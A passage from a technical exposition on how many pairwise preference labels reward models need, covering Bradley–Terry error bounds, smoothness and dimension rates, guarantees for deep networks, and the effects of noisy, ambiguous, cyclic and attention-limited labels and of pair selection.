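The rule of thumb is an approximation for large $N$. For linear rewards with Bradley–Terry noise, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao proved a bound of the same form that also holds for finite $N$. As Ge and colleagues quote it, the best-fitting weights $\hat w$ satisfy, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$(\hat w - w^*)^\top \Sigma_D\, (\hat w - w^*) \le C^2\, \frac{p + \log(1/\delta)}{N},$$

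where $w^*$ are the true weights, $\Sigma_D$ averages the products of the feature differences over the labelled pairs, and $C$ is a constant. For random pairs, the left side is about twice the squared centred error, so the rule of thumb would put $4p/N$ on the right. The theorem confirms the dependence on $p$ and $N$, but leaves the constant open.

That constant contains a factor that grows exponentially with the range of the rewards. The proof has to convert a small excess loss into a small error in the reward, and for this it needs to know how sharply the loss curves. The safe choice is the smallest curvature that can occur. If the largest possible difference in reward is $B$, this is

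$$\frac{1}{2 + e^{B} + e^{-B}},$$

and the bound divides by it. For $B = 2$, dividing by the curvature means multiplying by 9.5. For $B = 5$ the factor is 150, and for $B = 10$ it is about 22,000. The theorem of Luo and colleagues for neural networks contains the same division.

The factor is realistic if every question compares the best state with the worst. With a difference of 10, the worse state wins about once in 22,000 answers, and until that happens nobody can tell whether the difference is 10 or 20. For random pairs, the factor is far too large. If the ridge were five times as high, $B$ would be 10, but many pairs would still be close in reward, and the average information would be 0.086. Each parameter would then need about three times as many labels as it would with even answers, whereas a calculation from the worst-case curvature gives 5,500 times as many.

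A small centred error also doesn't guarantee the right weights when features rise and fall together. To estimate the weights, Ge and colleagues require the feature differences to vary by at least a minimum amount in every direction.

### A grid over the square

No weighted sum of the two coordinates fits the ridge, so the learner needs other features. One simple option is to cut the square into $m$ square cells of side $h$ and give each cell its own reward. This has two sources of error. Within a cell, the true reward rises or falls by $4h$ from one side to the other, so even the best constant has a mean squared error of $(4h)^2/12$. (This assumes that the crest runs along a boundary between cells.) The labels also leave some uncertainty about each cell's reward, which the rule of thumb puts at $2m/N$. Together,

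$$\text{squared centred error} \approx \frac{16h^2}{12} + \frac{2m}{N}.$$

Smaller cells reduce the first term but increase the second, because more cells are needed. In two dimensions, $m = 1/h^2$ and the total is smallest when the two terms are equal. With $h = 1/8$, for example, there are 64 cells and the first term is 0.0208. The second term equals the first when $N$ is 6,144. The sum is then 0.0417, so the centred error is 0.20.

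In one dimension the grid has $1/h$ cells and in three it has $1/h^3$. The reward still depends only on the first coordinate, but a learner who doesn't know this has to divide the others as well. Setting the terms equal gives these label counts:

| Side of a cell | Centred error | Labels, $d = 1$ | Labels, $d = 2$ | Labels, $d = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 0.41 | 96 | 384 | 1,536 |
| 1/8 | 0.20 | 768 | 6,144 | 49,152 |
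| 1/16 | 0.10 | 6,144 | 98,304 | 1,572,864 |

These estimates come from arithmetic, not from training a model. Uneven answers add about 15% to them. In one and three dimensions, a slightly different cell size would save less than a tenth of the labels. With 1,000 labels, the centred error is about 0.19 in one dimension, 0.32 in two and 0.44 in three, compared with 0.58 for a constant reward model.

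The grid uses more labels than necessary for this reward. If it divided only the first coordinate, it would need 6,144 labels for an error of 0.10 in any number of dimensions. A learner that fitted a sloping plane to each half of the square would need even fewer. Two planes can reproduce the ridge exactly, and they have six coefficients, one of which is the undetectable constant. By the rule of thumb, an error of 0.10 then takes 1,000 labels plus the extra labels needed for uneven answers, about a hundredth of what the full grid needs. The labeller and the true reward are the same in both cases, so the difference is due entirely to the learners' assumptions.

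### How dimension and smoothness set the rate

The grid calculation generalises to other rewards. Let $\beta$ be the smoothness of the true reward, which is 1 if its slope is bounded and 2 if its curvature is. With constants in each cell for $\beta = 1$, sloping planes for $\beta = 2$ and higher polynomials for smoother rewards, the approximation error shrinks like $h^\beta$. The number of coefficients grows like $h^{-d}$. The squared error is therefore of the order of

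$$h^{2\beta} + \frac{h^{-d}}{N},$$

and balancing the two terms gives

$$\text{squared centred error} \sim N^{-2\beta/(2\beta + d)}.$$

Halving the centred error then multiplies the number of labels by $2^{\,2 + d/\beta}$:

| Dimension $d$ | Factor for $\beta = 1$ | Factor for $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 3 | 32 | 11 |
| 4 | 64 | 16 |
| 6 | 256 | 32 |
| 10 | 4,096 | 128 |

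The factor is 4 in every dimension if the model has a fixed number of parameters and can reproduce the true reward. Otherwise, the factor depends only on the ratio $d/\beta$, so greater smoothness can offset higher dimension. For example, a four-dimensional cart-and-pole reward with bounded curvature has the same factor as a two-dimensional reward with bounded slope.

No method can improve on this rate for all rewards of a given smoothness. A flat reward with a small bump in every cell, pointing either up or down, shows why. Smoothness limits the height of each bump to about $h^\beta$. About $2Nh^d$ labels involve a state in a given cell, and each provides at most about $h^{2\beta}/4$ of information about the direction of that cell's bump. Unless $N h^{2\beta + d}$ is well above 1, any learner will get the direction of many bumps wrong, and its squared error will be of order $h^{2\beta}$.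 Setting $N h^{2\beta+d}$ equal to 1 gives the same rate as before. *Deep Ranking* cites a 1982 theorem by Stone on fitting a function to noisy measurements for the formal version of this limit.

The rate describes the worst reward in a very large class, so an actual reward can take far fewer labels to learn. Few rewards that people care about have independent bumps everywhere. The ridge, for example, has $\beta = 1$ only because of the kink at its crest and is straight elsewhere.

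### What theorems guarantee for deep networks

A neural network has no fixed cells, so it needs its own theorem. Luo and colleagues proved one in 2025. For a ReLU network of a prescribed size, the squared error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

$$(\log N)^2\, N^{-\beta/(d + 2\beta)},$$

plus a smaller term that depends on how high the probability should be. This exponent is half of the one for the grid. The factors in the table above therefore have to be squared, and in two dimensions with $\beta = 1$, guaranteeing half the error takes 256 times as many labels instead of 16.

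In the theorem, a labeller compares two actions from a finite set in the same state. Each action's reward must be bounded and have smoothness $\beta$ over the $d$-dimensional cube of states, and the comparisons must connect all the actions well enough. Luo and colleagues fix the zero point by making the rewards in each state sum to zero. The result therefore describes how well the network learns which action is better in a given state, but not whether one state is better than another.

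It also assumes that training finds the best-fitting network of the prescribed size, which is far larger than needed. For 10,000 labels in two dimensions and a reward with a kink like the ridge's, which puts $\beta$ just below 1 in their definition, the formulas give about 1,470 layers of 228 units. Such a network has about 76 million weights, although two hidden units can represent the ridge exactly.

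The missing half of the exponent seems to come from the proof rather than the networks. The proof splits the fitted network's excess loss into a part due to chance and a part due to imperfect approximation, and it loses a square root in bounding each part.

For the chance part, it bounds the largest gap, over all networks in the class, between average loss on the labels and expected loss. This gap is of order $\sqrt{S/N}$, where $S$ is the effective size of the class. But a network close to the true reward has nearly the same loss as the true reward on every label, so the difference between their average losses fluctuates much less. Proofs that use this fact get $S/N$ instead.

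For the approximation part, the proof relies on the loss changing at most in proportion to the reward. If the closest network is off by up to 0.1 on the ridge, this limits the excess loss to about 0.18. However, the true reward minimises the expected loss, so the excess loss near it grows only with the square of the error, which gives a limit of 0.005. Overall, the proof balances $\sqrt{S/N}$ against $h^\beta$, while the grid calculation balances $S/N$ against $h^{2\beta}$. Both give the same best size, but the proof's bound is only the square root of the grid calculation's.

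*Deep Ranking* regains the lost factor for a related model. It gives each of $n$ items a fixed strength and adds a network's output for the circumstances of the comparison. In tennis, a player's score might be a general level of ability plus an effect of age and playing surface. With $N$ comparisons, the error of the network part is at most a constant times

$$\Big(N^{-\beta/(2\beta + d)} + \sqrt{n/N}\Big)(\log N)^2.$$

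This bounds the error, not its square, so squaring the first term gives the full exponent $2\beta/(2\beta + d)$. The formulas for the network's width and depth are the same as in 2025, so the improvement comes from the analysis. The proof first shows that the estimated strengths stay within a bounded distance of the true ones, then expands the loss around the true strengths to use its curvature.

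The theorem requires the circumstances to be independent random draws that cover their whole space, and enough different pairs of items to be compared. These conditions are closer to the ridge example than those of the 2025 theorem, since both sides of a comparison are random points. The theorem covers the ridge example if a dummy item of zero strength is attached to each state. If every pair of dummy items is compared once, $N$ is about $n^2/2$, and for $\beta = 1$ and $d = 2$ both terms shrink like $N^{-1/4}$, as the grid's error does. The guarantee applies only to the best-fitting network, but according to the paper, gradient descent usually finds only a local optimum.

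In simulations with two-dimensional circumstances, averaged over 300 runs, the error fell as the true function became smoother and then levelled off. The formula predicts this, because beyond some point most of the error comes from uncertainty about the items' strengths.

Guarantees on regret are weaker still. Luo and colleagues bound regret by the cube root of the squared error, so under their 2025 rate for $\beta = 1$ and $d = 2$, the bound on regret shrinks as $N^{-1/12}$. Halving that bound takes 4,096 times as many labels. With the full exponent, it would take 64 times as many.

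### When error-free labels are faster

When the answers are noisy, the error of even the simplest model shrinks no faster than $1/\sqrt{N}$. If the labeller never makes mistakes and the learner knows the form of the reward, the error can shrink like $1/N$.

Suppose the learner knows everything about the ridge except the position of its crest. An error-free answer about two states shows which side of their midpoint the crest is on. After $N$ random pairs, the crest must lie between the two nearest midpoints, which are about $1/N$ apart on average. A thousand labels therefore narrow it to an interval about 0.001 wide. With Bradley–Terry noise, the same number of labels gives a standard error of about 0.012, and reducing that to 0.001 takes about 144,000 labels.

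Jourdan, Yüce and Flammarion (2025), in *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences*, prove a similar result for probability distributions. Their learner sees pairs of points drawn from a distribution with an unknown parameter and is told which point in each pair has the higher probability density. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean, that is the point closer to the mean, so each answer again places the mean on one side of a midpoint. From the points alone, the error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ after $n$ pairs. Error-free answers improve this to $1/n$, and a matching lower bound shows that no faster rate is possible. For normal distributions in $d$ dimensions, the bound on the error scales as $d^{3/2}/n$, up to logarithms, once $n$ is well above $d^2$.

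Jourdan and colleagues call their assumptions restrictive. The pairs come from the same distribution that defines the preferences, so many midpoints fall close to the unknown mean. The learner also has to treat every answer as a hard constraint. Minimising the usual logistic loss on the same error-free answers still gives a rate of only $1/\sqrt{n}$. Standard reward-model training may therefore not reach the faster rate, even with perfect synthetic labels.

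In simulations with 20 dimensions, an arbitrary parameter that agreed with all the answers was a poor estimate when there were few pairs. The best estimate was the parameter that made the observed points most probable while agreeing with all the answers.

For linear rewards, it matters whether the goal is the order or the weights. Ge and colleagues show that error-free answers about random pairs give a model that misorders at most a share $\varepsilon$ of fresh pairs after a number of labels of the order of

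$$\frac{p + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

Halving the error rate therefore takes about twice as many labels. But the weights may stay unknown after any number of labels. If all weights are positive and one option in every pair is better on every feature, each answer is known in advance and provides no information about the weights.

If the learner can construct its own pairs, about $p \log(\sqrt{p}/\varepsilon)$ error-free answers determine the weights to within $\varepsilon$, because each well-chosen question roughly halves the remaining range for one weight. For example, learning three weights that sum to 1 to within 0.01 takes about 14 answers. Noise removes this advantage, because the noisy version of the algorithm repeats every question and takes the majority answer. With Bradley–Terry noise, the number of repetitions grows as $16(p-1)/\varepsilon^2$, multiplied by a logarithmic factor.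 In the same example, that is about 320,000 repetitions per question before the logarithmic factor is included.

These fast rates don't apply to the centred error of a flexible reward model, because error-free comparisons between single states only determine how the states rank, and a nonlinear increasing transformation of the true reward would rank them the same way.

### Using the bounds with a fixed budget

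The deep-network theorems do not give usable label counts. For $\beta = 1$ and $d = 2$, both contain the expression $(\log N)^2 N^{-1/4}$. Even if every constant were 1, this would fall below 1 only after about 200 billion labels, and even a model that assigns the same reward everywhere has an error below 1 on the ridge. The actual constants include the worst-case curvature and others that the proofs do not specify.

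The exponents can also be far too pessimistic. The tennis data in *Deep Ranking* contain 21,385 matches between 389 players, with 66 numbers describing each match. For $\beta = 1$ and $d = 66$, the rate $N^{-\beta/(2\beta+d)}$ is 0.86, so going from one match to 21,385 would reduce the error by only 14%. Yet the model with a network predicted 64.6% of later winners correctly, compared with 60.7% for a model using only players' strengths. Adding a linear effect of the 66 numbers to the strengths gave 63.4%, so much of the improvement came from a simple relationship.

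The number of labels needed also depends on how the learned reward will be used. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studies policies that are penalised for moving away from a reference policy, as is common when fine-tuning language models. On the order of $1/\varepsilon$ labels are enough to come within $\varepsilon$ of the best penalised result, compared with $1/\varepsilon^2$ in standard reinforcement learning. The penalty makes the best policy change gradually with the reward, so a small error in the reward lowers the result by only about the square of the error. An agent that takes the highest learned reward can lose an amount proportional to the error itself.

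For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is the difference between 100 and 10,000 labels, up to constants. The constants also matter, because the one in their online learning bound grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Their basic theorem also assumes a finite list of candidate preference models that includes the true one, which removes the problem of approximating an unknown surface.

The rule of thumb gives a best case for planning. With 1,000 labels and a target error of 0.2, the learner can fit about 20 free parameters, and only if they are the right ones. The exponents can be used to extrapolate from a pilot experiment in which the true reward is known. Suppose the centred error is 0.30 after 500 labels from a simulated labeller and 0.20 after 2,000. If the error keeps falling at that pace, reaching 0.10 will take about 21,000 labels, compared with 32,000 at the rate for $\beta = 1$ and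 $d = 2$, and 8,000 at the rate for a fixed number of parameters. A budget of 5,000 labels would therefore probably not be enough to reach 0.10 with that reward model, though it might be with one that suits the problem better.

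## Noisy, ambiguous and contradictory labels

The label counts so far assume that answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. People also answer some questions carelessly, compare options they like almost equally, and give answers that form cycles, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. More labels average out careless answers and slowly show which of two close options people prefer, but they don't remove a cycle that is really present in people's preferences.

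### Random errors

Suppose a labeller tosses a coin for a share $m$ of the questions and follows the Bradley–Terry model for the rest. If the better of two states leads by $\Delta$, the labeller prefers it with probability

$$(1-m)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \frac{m}{2}.$$

This is still above one half, so the majority answer for any pair will be right given enough labels. If the pairs are chosen at random, a flexible reward model also eventually learns the right order, because a better state wins a larger share of its comparisons.

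If a fraction $m$ of the answers are coin tosses, this multiplies the information in a label for a nearly tied pair by $(1-m)^2$. For these pairs, the same precision takes 23% more labels if a tenth of the answers are coin tosses, and four times as many if half are.

However, more labels don't correct the scale. With $m = 0.1$, people prefer the crest of the ridge to its edge 84% of the time instead of 88%. A model that doesn't account for the coin tosses estimates the difference as 1.68 instead of the true 2.

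### Options too close to call

If two states differ in reward by 0.1, a labeler picks the better one only 52.5% of the time. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) proves a lower bound on the number of answers any method needs to identify the better state. For a difference of 0.1 and an error rate of at most 5%, the bound is 324 answers, while a majority vote needs about 1,080. Halving the difference quadruples both numbers.

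Choosing the wrong one of these two states gives a regret of only 0.1. Pairs with close rewards take the most labels to order correctly, but mistakes on them matter least, so regret can be low even when many of them are in the wrong order.

Luo and colleagues make this precise with a *margin condition*. Take the best action in a situation and any alternative, and look at how far above one half the probability of preferring the best action is. The condition limits the share of situations in which this lead is at most $t$:

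$$\text{share of situations with a lead of at most } t \;\le\; c\, t^{\alpha/(1-\alpha)}.$$

The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. Near 0, the condition allows close calls almost everywhere, and near 1 it practically rules them out. Luo and colleagues prove that

$$\text{regret} \le C \cdot (\text{squared error})^{1/(3 - 2\alpha)},$$

so the exponent rises from 1/3 without the condition towards 1 as close calls disappear. In one of their examples, the probability of preferring the better of two actions is spread evenly between 1/2 and 1. The share of situations with a lead of at most $t$ is then $2t$, which gives $\alpha = 1/2$ and an exponent of 1/2. A choice between two random states on the ridge also has $\alpha = 1/2$.

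The proof splits the situations by whether the best action leads by more or less than some reward difference $h$. When the lead is smaller than $h$, a mistake loses little reward, and such situations are rare under the margin condition. When the lead is larger, the agent chooses wrongly only if the learned rewards are off by at least $h$ in total, which can happen in at most a share of order $(\text{squared error})/h^2$ of situations. Choosing $h$ to balance the reward lost in the two cases gives the exponent.

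A small change to the proof improves the exponent in this upper bound. For large leads, the proof assumes that every mistake causes the largest possible loss. But an agent picks a worse action only if the errors in the two learned rewards add up to at least the true difference in reward, so the loss can't exceed the sum of those errors. This gives an exponent of $1/(2-\alpha)$, which is 1/2 even without a margin condition. The table shows the factor by which the number of labels must grow to halve each bound if the squared error shrinks like $N^{-1/2}$, the grid's rate for $d = 2$ and bounded slope.

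| $\alpha$ | Exponent in the theorem | More labels to halve that bound | Improved exponent | More labels to halve that bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 64 times | 1/2 | 16 times |
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 16 times | 2/3 | 8 times |
| 3/4 | 2/3 | 8 times | 4/5 | 5.7 times |
| Close to 1 | 1 | 4 times | 1 | 4 times |

The margin condition depends on the task and the people judging it, so collecting more labels doesn't change $\alpha$. The value of $\alpha$ affects how often the agent chooses wrongly more than how much it loses. Luo and colleagues bound the share of wrong choices by the squared error to the power $\alpha/(3-2\alpha)$. At $\alpha = 0$ this power is zero, so the bound is useless, because an agent can keep getting near ties wrong however accurate the learned reward is.

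### Replacing labels with ambiguous ones

Luo and colleagues also tested the effect of ambiguous labels in a simulation with a known reward. They drew 16,384 training situations from a ten-dimensional cube, with two actions in each. One action's reward was a sine wave across the cube and the other's was its negative. They replaced the true preference probability with a random number between 0.4 and 0.6 in between 10% and 80% of the training and evaluation samples. They then trained a network of depth 4 and width 64 and measured its regret on clean test data.

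Regret rose and varied more between runs as the share of ambiguous samples increased. The same happened with two other wavy rewards, and with noise based on the normal distribution instead of the logistic function.

This supports the claim that ambiguous labels make learning harder, but it is a weak test of the margin condition. The random probabilities average one half and don't depend on which action is better, so the altered labels are coin tosses. They shrink every lead by the same factor, which changes the constant $c$ but not $\alpha$. With 80% coin tosses, the 16,384 labels contain no more information than about 655 clean ones, so the rise in regret is unsurprising.

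Luo and colleagues suggest that filtering out ambiguous samples may be necessary in practice. Filtering makes sense if the labeller was guessing, but if the two options really are close, an even split of labels is useful evidence that their rewards are similar, and filtering discards that evidence.

### Answers that form cycles

A single cycle among three answers isn't evidence that anything is wrong. If three states have rewards 2, 1 and 0, a labeller who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and compares each pair once will produce a cycle about 13% of the time.

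What the Bradley–Terry model does rule out is a preferred direction. Let $\ell_{ij}$ be the log-odds of preferring $i$ to $j$. Cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A are more common than cycles in the other direction by a factor of

$$e^{\,\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BC} + \ell_{CA}}.$$

If every $\ell_{ij}$ is a difference of rewards $r_i - r_j$, the sum in the exponent is zero, as a column of the American Mathematical Society shows (AMS, 2012), because each reward is added once and subtracted once around the cycle. Both directions around the cycle are then equally common.

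Xing proves the converse, that if the log-odds sum to zero around every loop and the compared pairs connect all the items, then some reward function reproduces the log-odds exactly. In one such function, one item has a reward of zero, and every other item's reward is the sum of the log-odds along any path from that item to the first. Every path gives the same sum because the log-odds around each loop sum to zero.

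*Inferring utility functions*, a 2022 post on the AI Alignment Forum, reports training a small network with the Bradley–Terry loss on comparisons between items in a short list. When the answers were consistent, the network sorted the list correctly and gave the items roughly evenly spaced utilities. It still found the right order when 10% of the choices were random. When some of the preferences formed a loop, it recovered a reasonable approximation of the order but placed the utilities near the loop closer together.

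The experiment used only a few discrete items, so it provides little evidence about how many labels a continuous space needs. Its results also have a simple explanation. If every pair is compared equally often, the best Bradley–Terry fit depends only on how many comparisons each item wins. In a sorted list, each item beats one more item than the item below it does, so the fitted rewards are roughly evenly spaced whatever the true values are. Three items in a loop each beat one of the others and lose to one, so they get the same reward if they also do equally well against the rest of the list.

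The post suggested that squeezed utilities might show which options people really value about equally, since people tend to confuse similar options. That's plausible if the loop comes from confusion. But the fit gives the same three rewards to a labeller who is indifferent between the items and to one who follows the loop 95% of the time. Only the answers to individual pairs distinguish the two, however many labels are collected.

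### Separating the cyclic part

A reader replied in the comments that no neural network is needed for this. Any set of preferences splits in exactly one way into a part that comes from a utility function and a purely cyclic part. Mathematicians call this the Hodge decomposition. If people compare all pairs of $n$ items equally often, the formulas are

$$r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \ell_{ij}, \qquad c_{ij} = \ell_{ij} - (r_i - r_j).$$

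The reward $r_i$ is the item's average log-odds against all items, counting zero against itself. The cyclic part $c_{ij}$ is the part of a pair's log-odds that the rewards can't explain, and it sums to zero over each item's opponents. Xing proves that when all the log-odds are small, a Bradley–Terry fit approaches the rewards $r_i$ and discards $c_{ij}$. Any reward function then has an extra loss per label of at least about one eighth of the average squared cyclic part.

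A continuous space can have cyclic preferences too. Suppose that someone judging states on the square likes the ridge but also treats the second coordinate like the position of a clock hand, and prefers whichever state is slightly ahead:

$$\ell(a, b) = r^*(a) - r^*(b) + \sin\big(2\pi(a_2 - b_2)\big).$$

If three states have the same first coordinate and second coordinates of 0, 1/3 and 2/3, the labeller prefers the second to the first, the third to the second and the first to the third, each with 70% probability. The sine term averages out over random pairs, so the fit approaches a slightly flattened ridge. It predicts 50% for each of the three pairs, even after a million labels.

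The outcome is very different if every labelled pair consists of nearby states. For a small gap, the sine is close to $2\pi(a_2 - b_2)$, which is the difference between the two states under a reward that rises linearly with the second coordinate. The learned reward then climbs by about 6.3 from the bottom of the square to the top, three times the height of the ridge. It fits the nearby pairs almost perfectly because none of them spans the full cycle. So if preferences are cyclic, the choice of pairs affects which reward the fit approaches, as well as how quickly it does so.

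Random pairs don't form loops, so testing for cycles requires picking triples of states and asking about all three pairs many times. With 100 answers per pair and roughly even splits, the loop sum has a standard error of about 0.35. That error is small enough to detect the clock's cycle, which has a loop sum of 2.6, but not a cycle a tenth as strong.

### Convergence to the closest Bradley–Terry model

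Pukdee and colleagues used a simulation to check that a fit approaches the closest Bradley–Terry model when the real preferences don't follow any reward. It had 16 discrete items, each described by 128 random numbers. Every item served both as an option and as a context for judging the options. A two-layer network computed the true reward, a similarity score between −1 and 1, and they trained a network of the same design to learn it.

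They ran the experiment both with Bradley–Terry preferences and with cycles added. To add a cycle, they took three items and raised each one's probability of beating one of the other two, while lowering its probability of beating the other by the same amount. Because these changes cancel for every item, the closest Bradley–Terry model still has the original rewards. The table gives averages over five seeds. Reward error is the root mean square difference from the true reward, and probability error is the average absolute error in the predicted preference probabilities, in percentage points.

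| Labels | Reward error, Bradley–Terry | Reward error, with cycles | Probability error, Bradley–Terry | Probability error, with cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.242 | 0.253 | 6.9 | 10.2 |
| 512 | 0.245 | 0.245 | 6.9 | 10.0 |
| 2,048 | 0.191 | 0.210 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| 8,192 | 0.152 | 0.150 | 4.3 | 8.1 |
| 32,768 | 0.102 | 0.103 | 2.9 | 7.2 |
| 131,072 | 0.098 | 0.073 | 2.8 | 6.6 |

The reward error falls at about the same pace in both settings. With five seeds, the gap in the last row could be due to chance. But the probability error stays much higher with cycles. With 131,072 labels it is 6.6 points, almost as high as after 128 labels without cycles. Someone who saw only the probability error might buy more labels, hoping to bring it down to 3 points, although most of the remaining error is due to the cycles.

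The reward error in the Bradley–Terry setting also falls slowly, by a factor of 2.5 between 512 and 131,072 labels. An error proportional to $1/\sqrt{N}$ would fall by a factor of 16. A table with a separate reward for each option in each context has 240 free parameters, so the rule of thumb gives it an error of about 0.06 with 131,072 labels. The network's error is larger, and the cause is probably something other than a shortage of labels, perhaps the training procedure.

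Pukdee and colleagues also say that the Bradley–Terry model is appropriate if, in a given context, the preferred and rejected options are drawn independently, each from its own distribution. The reward is then the logarithm of the ratio between the two densities. If someone instead produces each preferred option by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and the model may be the wrong choice.

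### When every majority is right and the ranking is wrong

In that simulation the contradictions cancelled by design. Xing shows what can happen when they don't. People may miss a difference because it takes effort to see, so Xing models the log-odds as

$$\ell_{ij} = \eta_{ij} + \kappa_{ij}\,(r^*_i - r^*_j).$$

The multiplier $\kappa_{ij}$ measures how much attention the difference gets, and $\eta_{ij}$ is a default tendency unrelated to reward, such as a habit of picking the first option. If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, the fit only rescales the true reward. This no longer holds when some differences are easier to notice than others.

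Suppose options A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. People find B's advantage over C obvious but have to look hard to see what is good about A:

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Preference for the better option | Prediction of the fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

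The majority is right about every pair. But if each pair comes up equally often, B wins 64% of its comparisons and A only 60%, so the Bradley–Terry fit ranks B first. With C's reward set to zero, the fitted rewards are about 1.11 for B and 0.98 for A. B ranks first because it beats C decisively, even though it loses to A. Collecting more labels increases the model's confidence in this wrong order.

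A ranking that agreed with as many majorities as possible would get this example right. But finding it requires enough answers about each pair to know the majority, and random pairs in a continuous space don't provide them. The ranking also doesn't recover the size of the differences. Xing proves that, without defaults, any rewards that order each compared pair as the majority does can produce the same probabilities, given suitable attention. If defaults can take any value, any rewards can produce them. A bigger network can't resolve this, because the labels are equally likely under all of these explanations.

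An even split can therefore mean that the options are equally good or that one is much better in a way people overlook. By Xing's bound, it takes at least 324 labels to detect a true difference of 0.1 that gets normal attention. A difference of 1 takes just as many if people give it a tenth of the normal attention, and no number of labels is enough if they ignore it completely.

Uneven attention can also distort a reward without creating any cycles. In a data set that Xing analysed, 25 people made 31,854 comparisons between tilted bars, choosing the one closer to a target angle. The slope linking the true difference to the log-odds ranged from 0.45 for the least sensitive person to 2.70 for the most sensitive. If the most sensitive person labelled only pairs on the left half of the ridge and the least sensitive only pairs on the right, a network that joined the halves at the crest would place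 the left edge 5.4 below it and the right edge only 0.9 below. A state at the right edge, with a true reward of 0, would get the same learned reward as a state on the left with a true reward of 1.67. The network would fit the labels in each half perfectly, so held-out pairs of the same kind wouldn't expose the problem. Assigning pairs to people at random would avoid it.

Xing looked for cycles in real preferences using 57,477 votes on 64 older language models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of chatbot answers. Dropping ties, and then pairs of models with fewer than 100 remaining votes, left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs drawn from 32 models. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the squared log-odds, against an average of 2.5% in votes simulated from a Bradley–Terry model. Under that model, a share this high would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. When Xing counted ties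 as half a win for each side, the result was no longer significant at the 5% level.

So no single score per model fits these votes exactly, but the best set of scores loses only 0.0034 bits per comparison. Limited attention is one possible cause, but Xing points out that the votes also pool many people and many kinds of question, which can create cycles even if each person is consistent.

Recording response times may help more than collecting extra labels. In the comparisons of tilted bars, people took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single response time contained 0.035 bits of information about the size of the difference, while a single answer contained 0.0001 bits. Xing recommends recording response times for this reason. However, the differences in that task were visible to anyone. Nobody has shown with these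 data that response times can distinguish a real tie from a large difference the person never noticed.

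## Choosing which pairs to label

Labels cost about the same whichever states they compare, but some pairs give a reward model far more information than others. Pairs of states with nearly equal reward give the most precise estimate of the difference between them, but they need the most labels to show which state is better. The table shows both effects for labellers who follow the Bradley–Terry model, where ± is one standard error.

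| True difference | Better state preferred | Answers for a 95% chance that the majority is right | Answers to measure the difference to ±0.2 | Answers to measure the reward's height to ±10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | No better state | 100 | Impossible |
| 1 | 73% | 11 | 127 | 509 |
| 2 | 88% | 3 | 238 | 238 |
| 4 | 98% | 1 | 1,415 | 354 |

The last column assumes that the learner knows the shape of the reward but not its height, the factor that multiplies every difference. Comparing two equally good states gives no information about the height, because their difference is zero at any height. For a difference $\Delta$, one answer gives $\Delta^2 P(1-P)$ of information about the height. This is largest at a difference of about 2.4, where people choose the better state 92% of the time. The best difference between paired states therefore depends on what the learner still needs to find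 out.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, combine the two effects in one formula. If the reward is a weighted sum of features $\phi$, the information that a set of labels carries about the weights is

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\big(\phi(a_i)-\phi(b_i)\big)\big(\phi(a_i)-\phi(b_i)\big)^\top,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that people prefer $a_i$ to $b_i$. The factor $p_i(1-p_i)$ favours close calls, and the rest of the formula favours states whose features are far apart. A good pair therefore has very different features but similar rewards.

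People may also answer close calls more carelessly than the model assumes. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) warns that a robot that only tries to minimise its uncertainty can ask questions that are very hard to answer, and proposes weighing the information in a correct answer against the person's ability to give one. For example, if people answer half of the exact ties at random, the information about a small difference falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 per answer, which is less than the 0.105 from a pair with a difference of 2 that people answer attentively.

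### Measuring connectivity

Pairs with ideal margins are still a poor choice if they all come from one corner of the space. Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a set of comparisons ties the space together. Let $P$ be the distribution of compared pairs, $Q$ the distribution of states on which the reward model has to work, and $\mathcal{H}$ the set of reward functions it can represent. For a single context, their *connectivity* is

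$$\lambda = \inf_{f, g \in \mathcal{H}} \frac{\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[(\Delta f - \Delta g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}_Q(f - g)}, \qquad \Delta f = f(a) - f(b).$$

The denominator measures how much two reward functions differ over the states, ignoring any additive constant. The numerator measures how much of that difference is detectable from the compared pairs. The infimum corresponds to the two functions whose difference is hardest to detect. If $\lambda$ is near zero, two clearly different rewards make almost the same predictions for every labelled pair.

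Random pairs are a useful benchmark. If both states are drawn independently from $Q$, the numerator is exactly twice the denominator for any two functions, so $\lambda = 2$ for every model.

For a finite list of $m$ items with separate rewards, connectivity becomes $m\lambda_2(L)$. Here $L$ is the Laplacian of the comparison graph, a matrix with each item's total share of comparisons on the diagonal and minus each pair's share elsewhere, and $\lambda_2$ is its second-smallest eigenvalue. For 1,000 items this gives:

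| Which pairs people compare | Connectivity |
|---|---|
| Random pairs | 2.0 |
| Every item with the same fixed item | 1.0 |
| Only neighbours in a fixed order | 0.00001 |
| Two groups with no comparisons between them | 0 |

Comparing every item with one fixed item only halves the connectivity. Comparing each item only with its neighbours in a chain works very badly, because errors too small to notice in any one comparison can add up over 999 links.

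For a linear reward, connectivity is the smallest eigenvalue of

$$\Sigma_Q^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_P\,\Sigma_Q^{-1/2},$$

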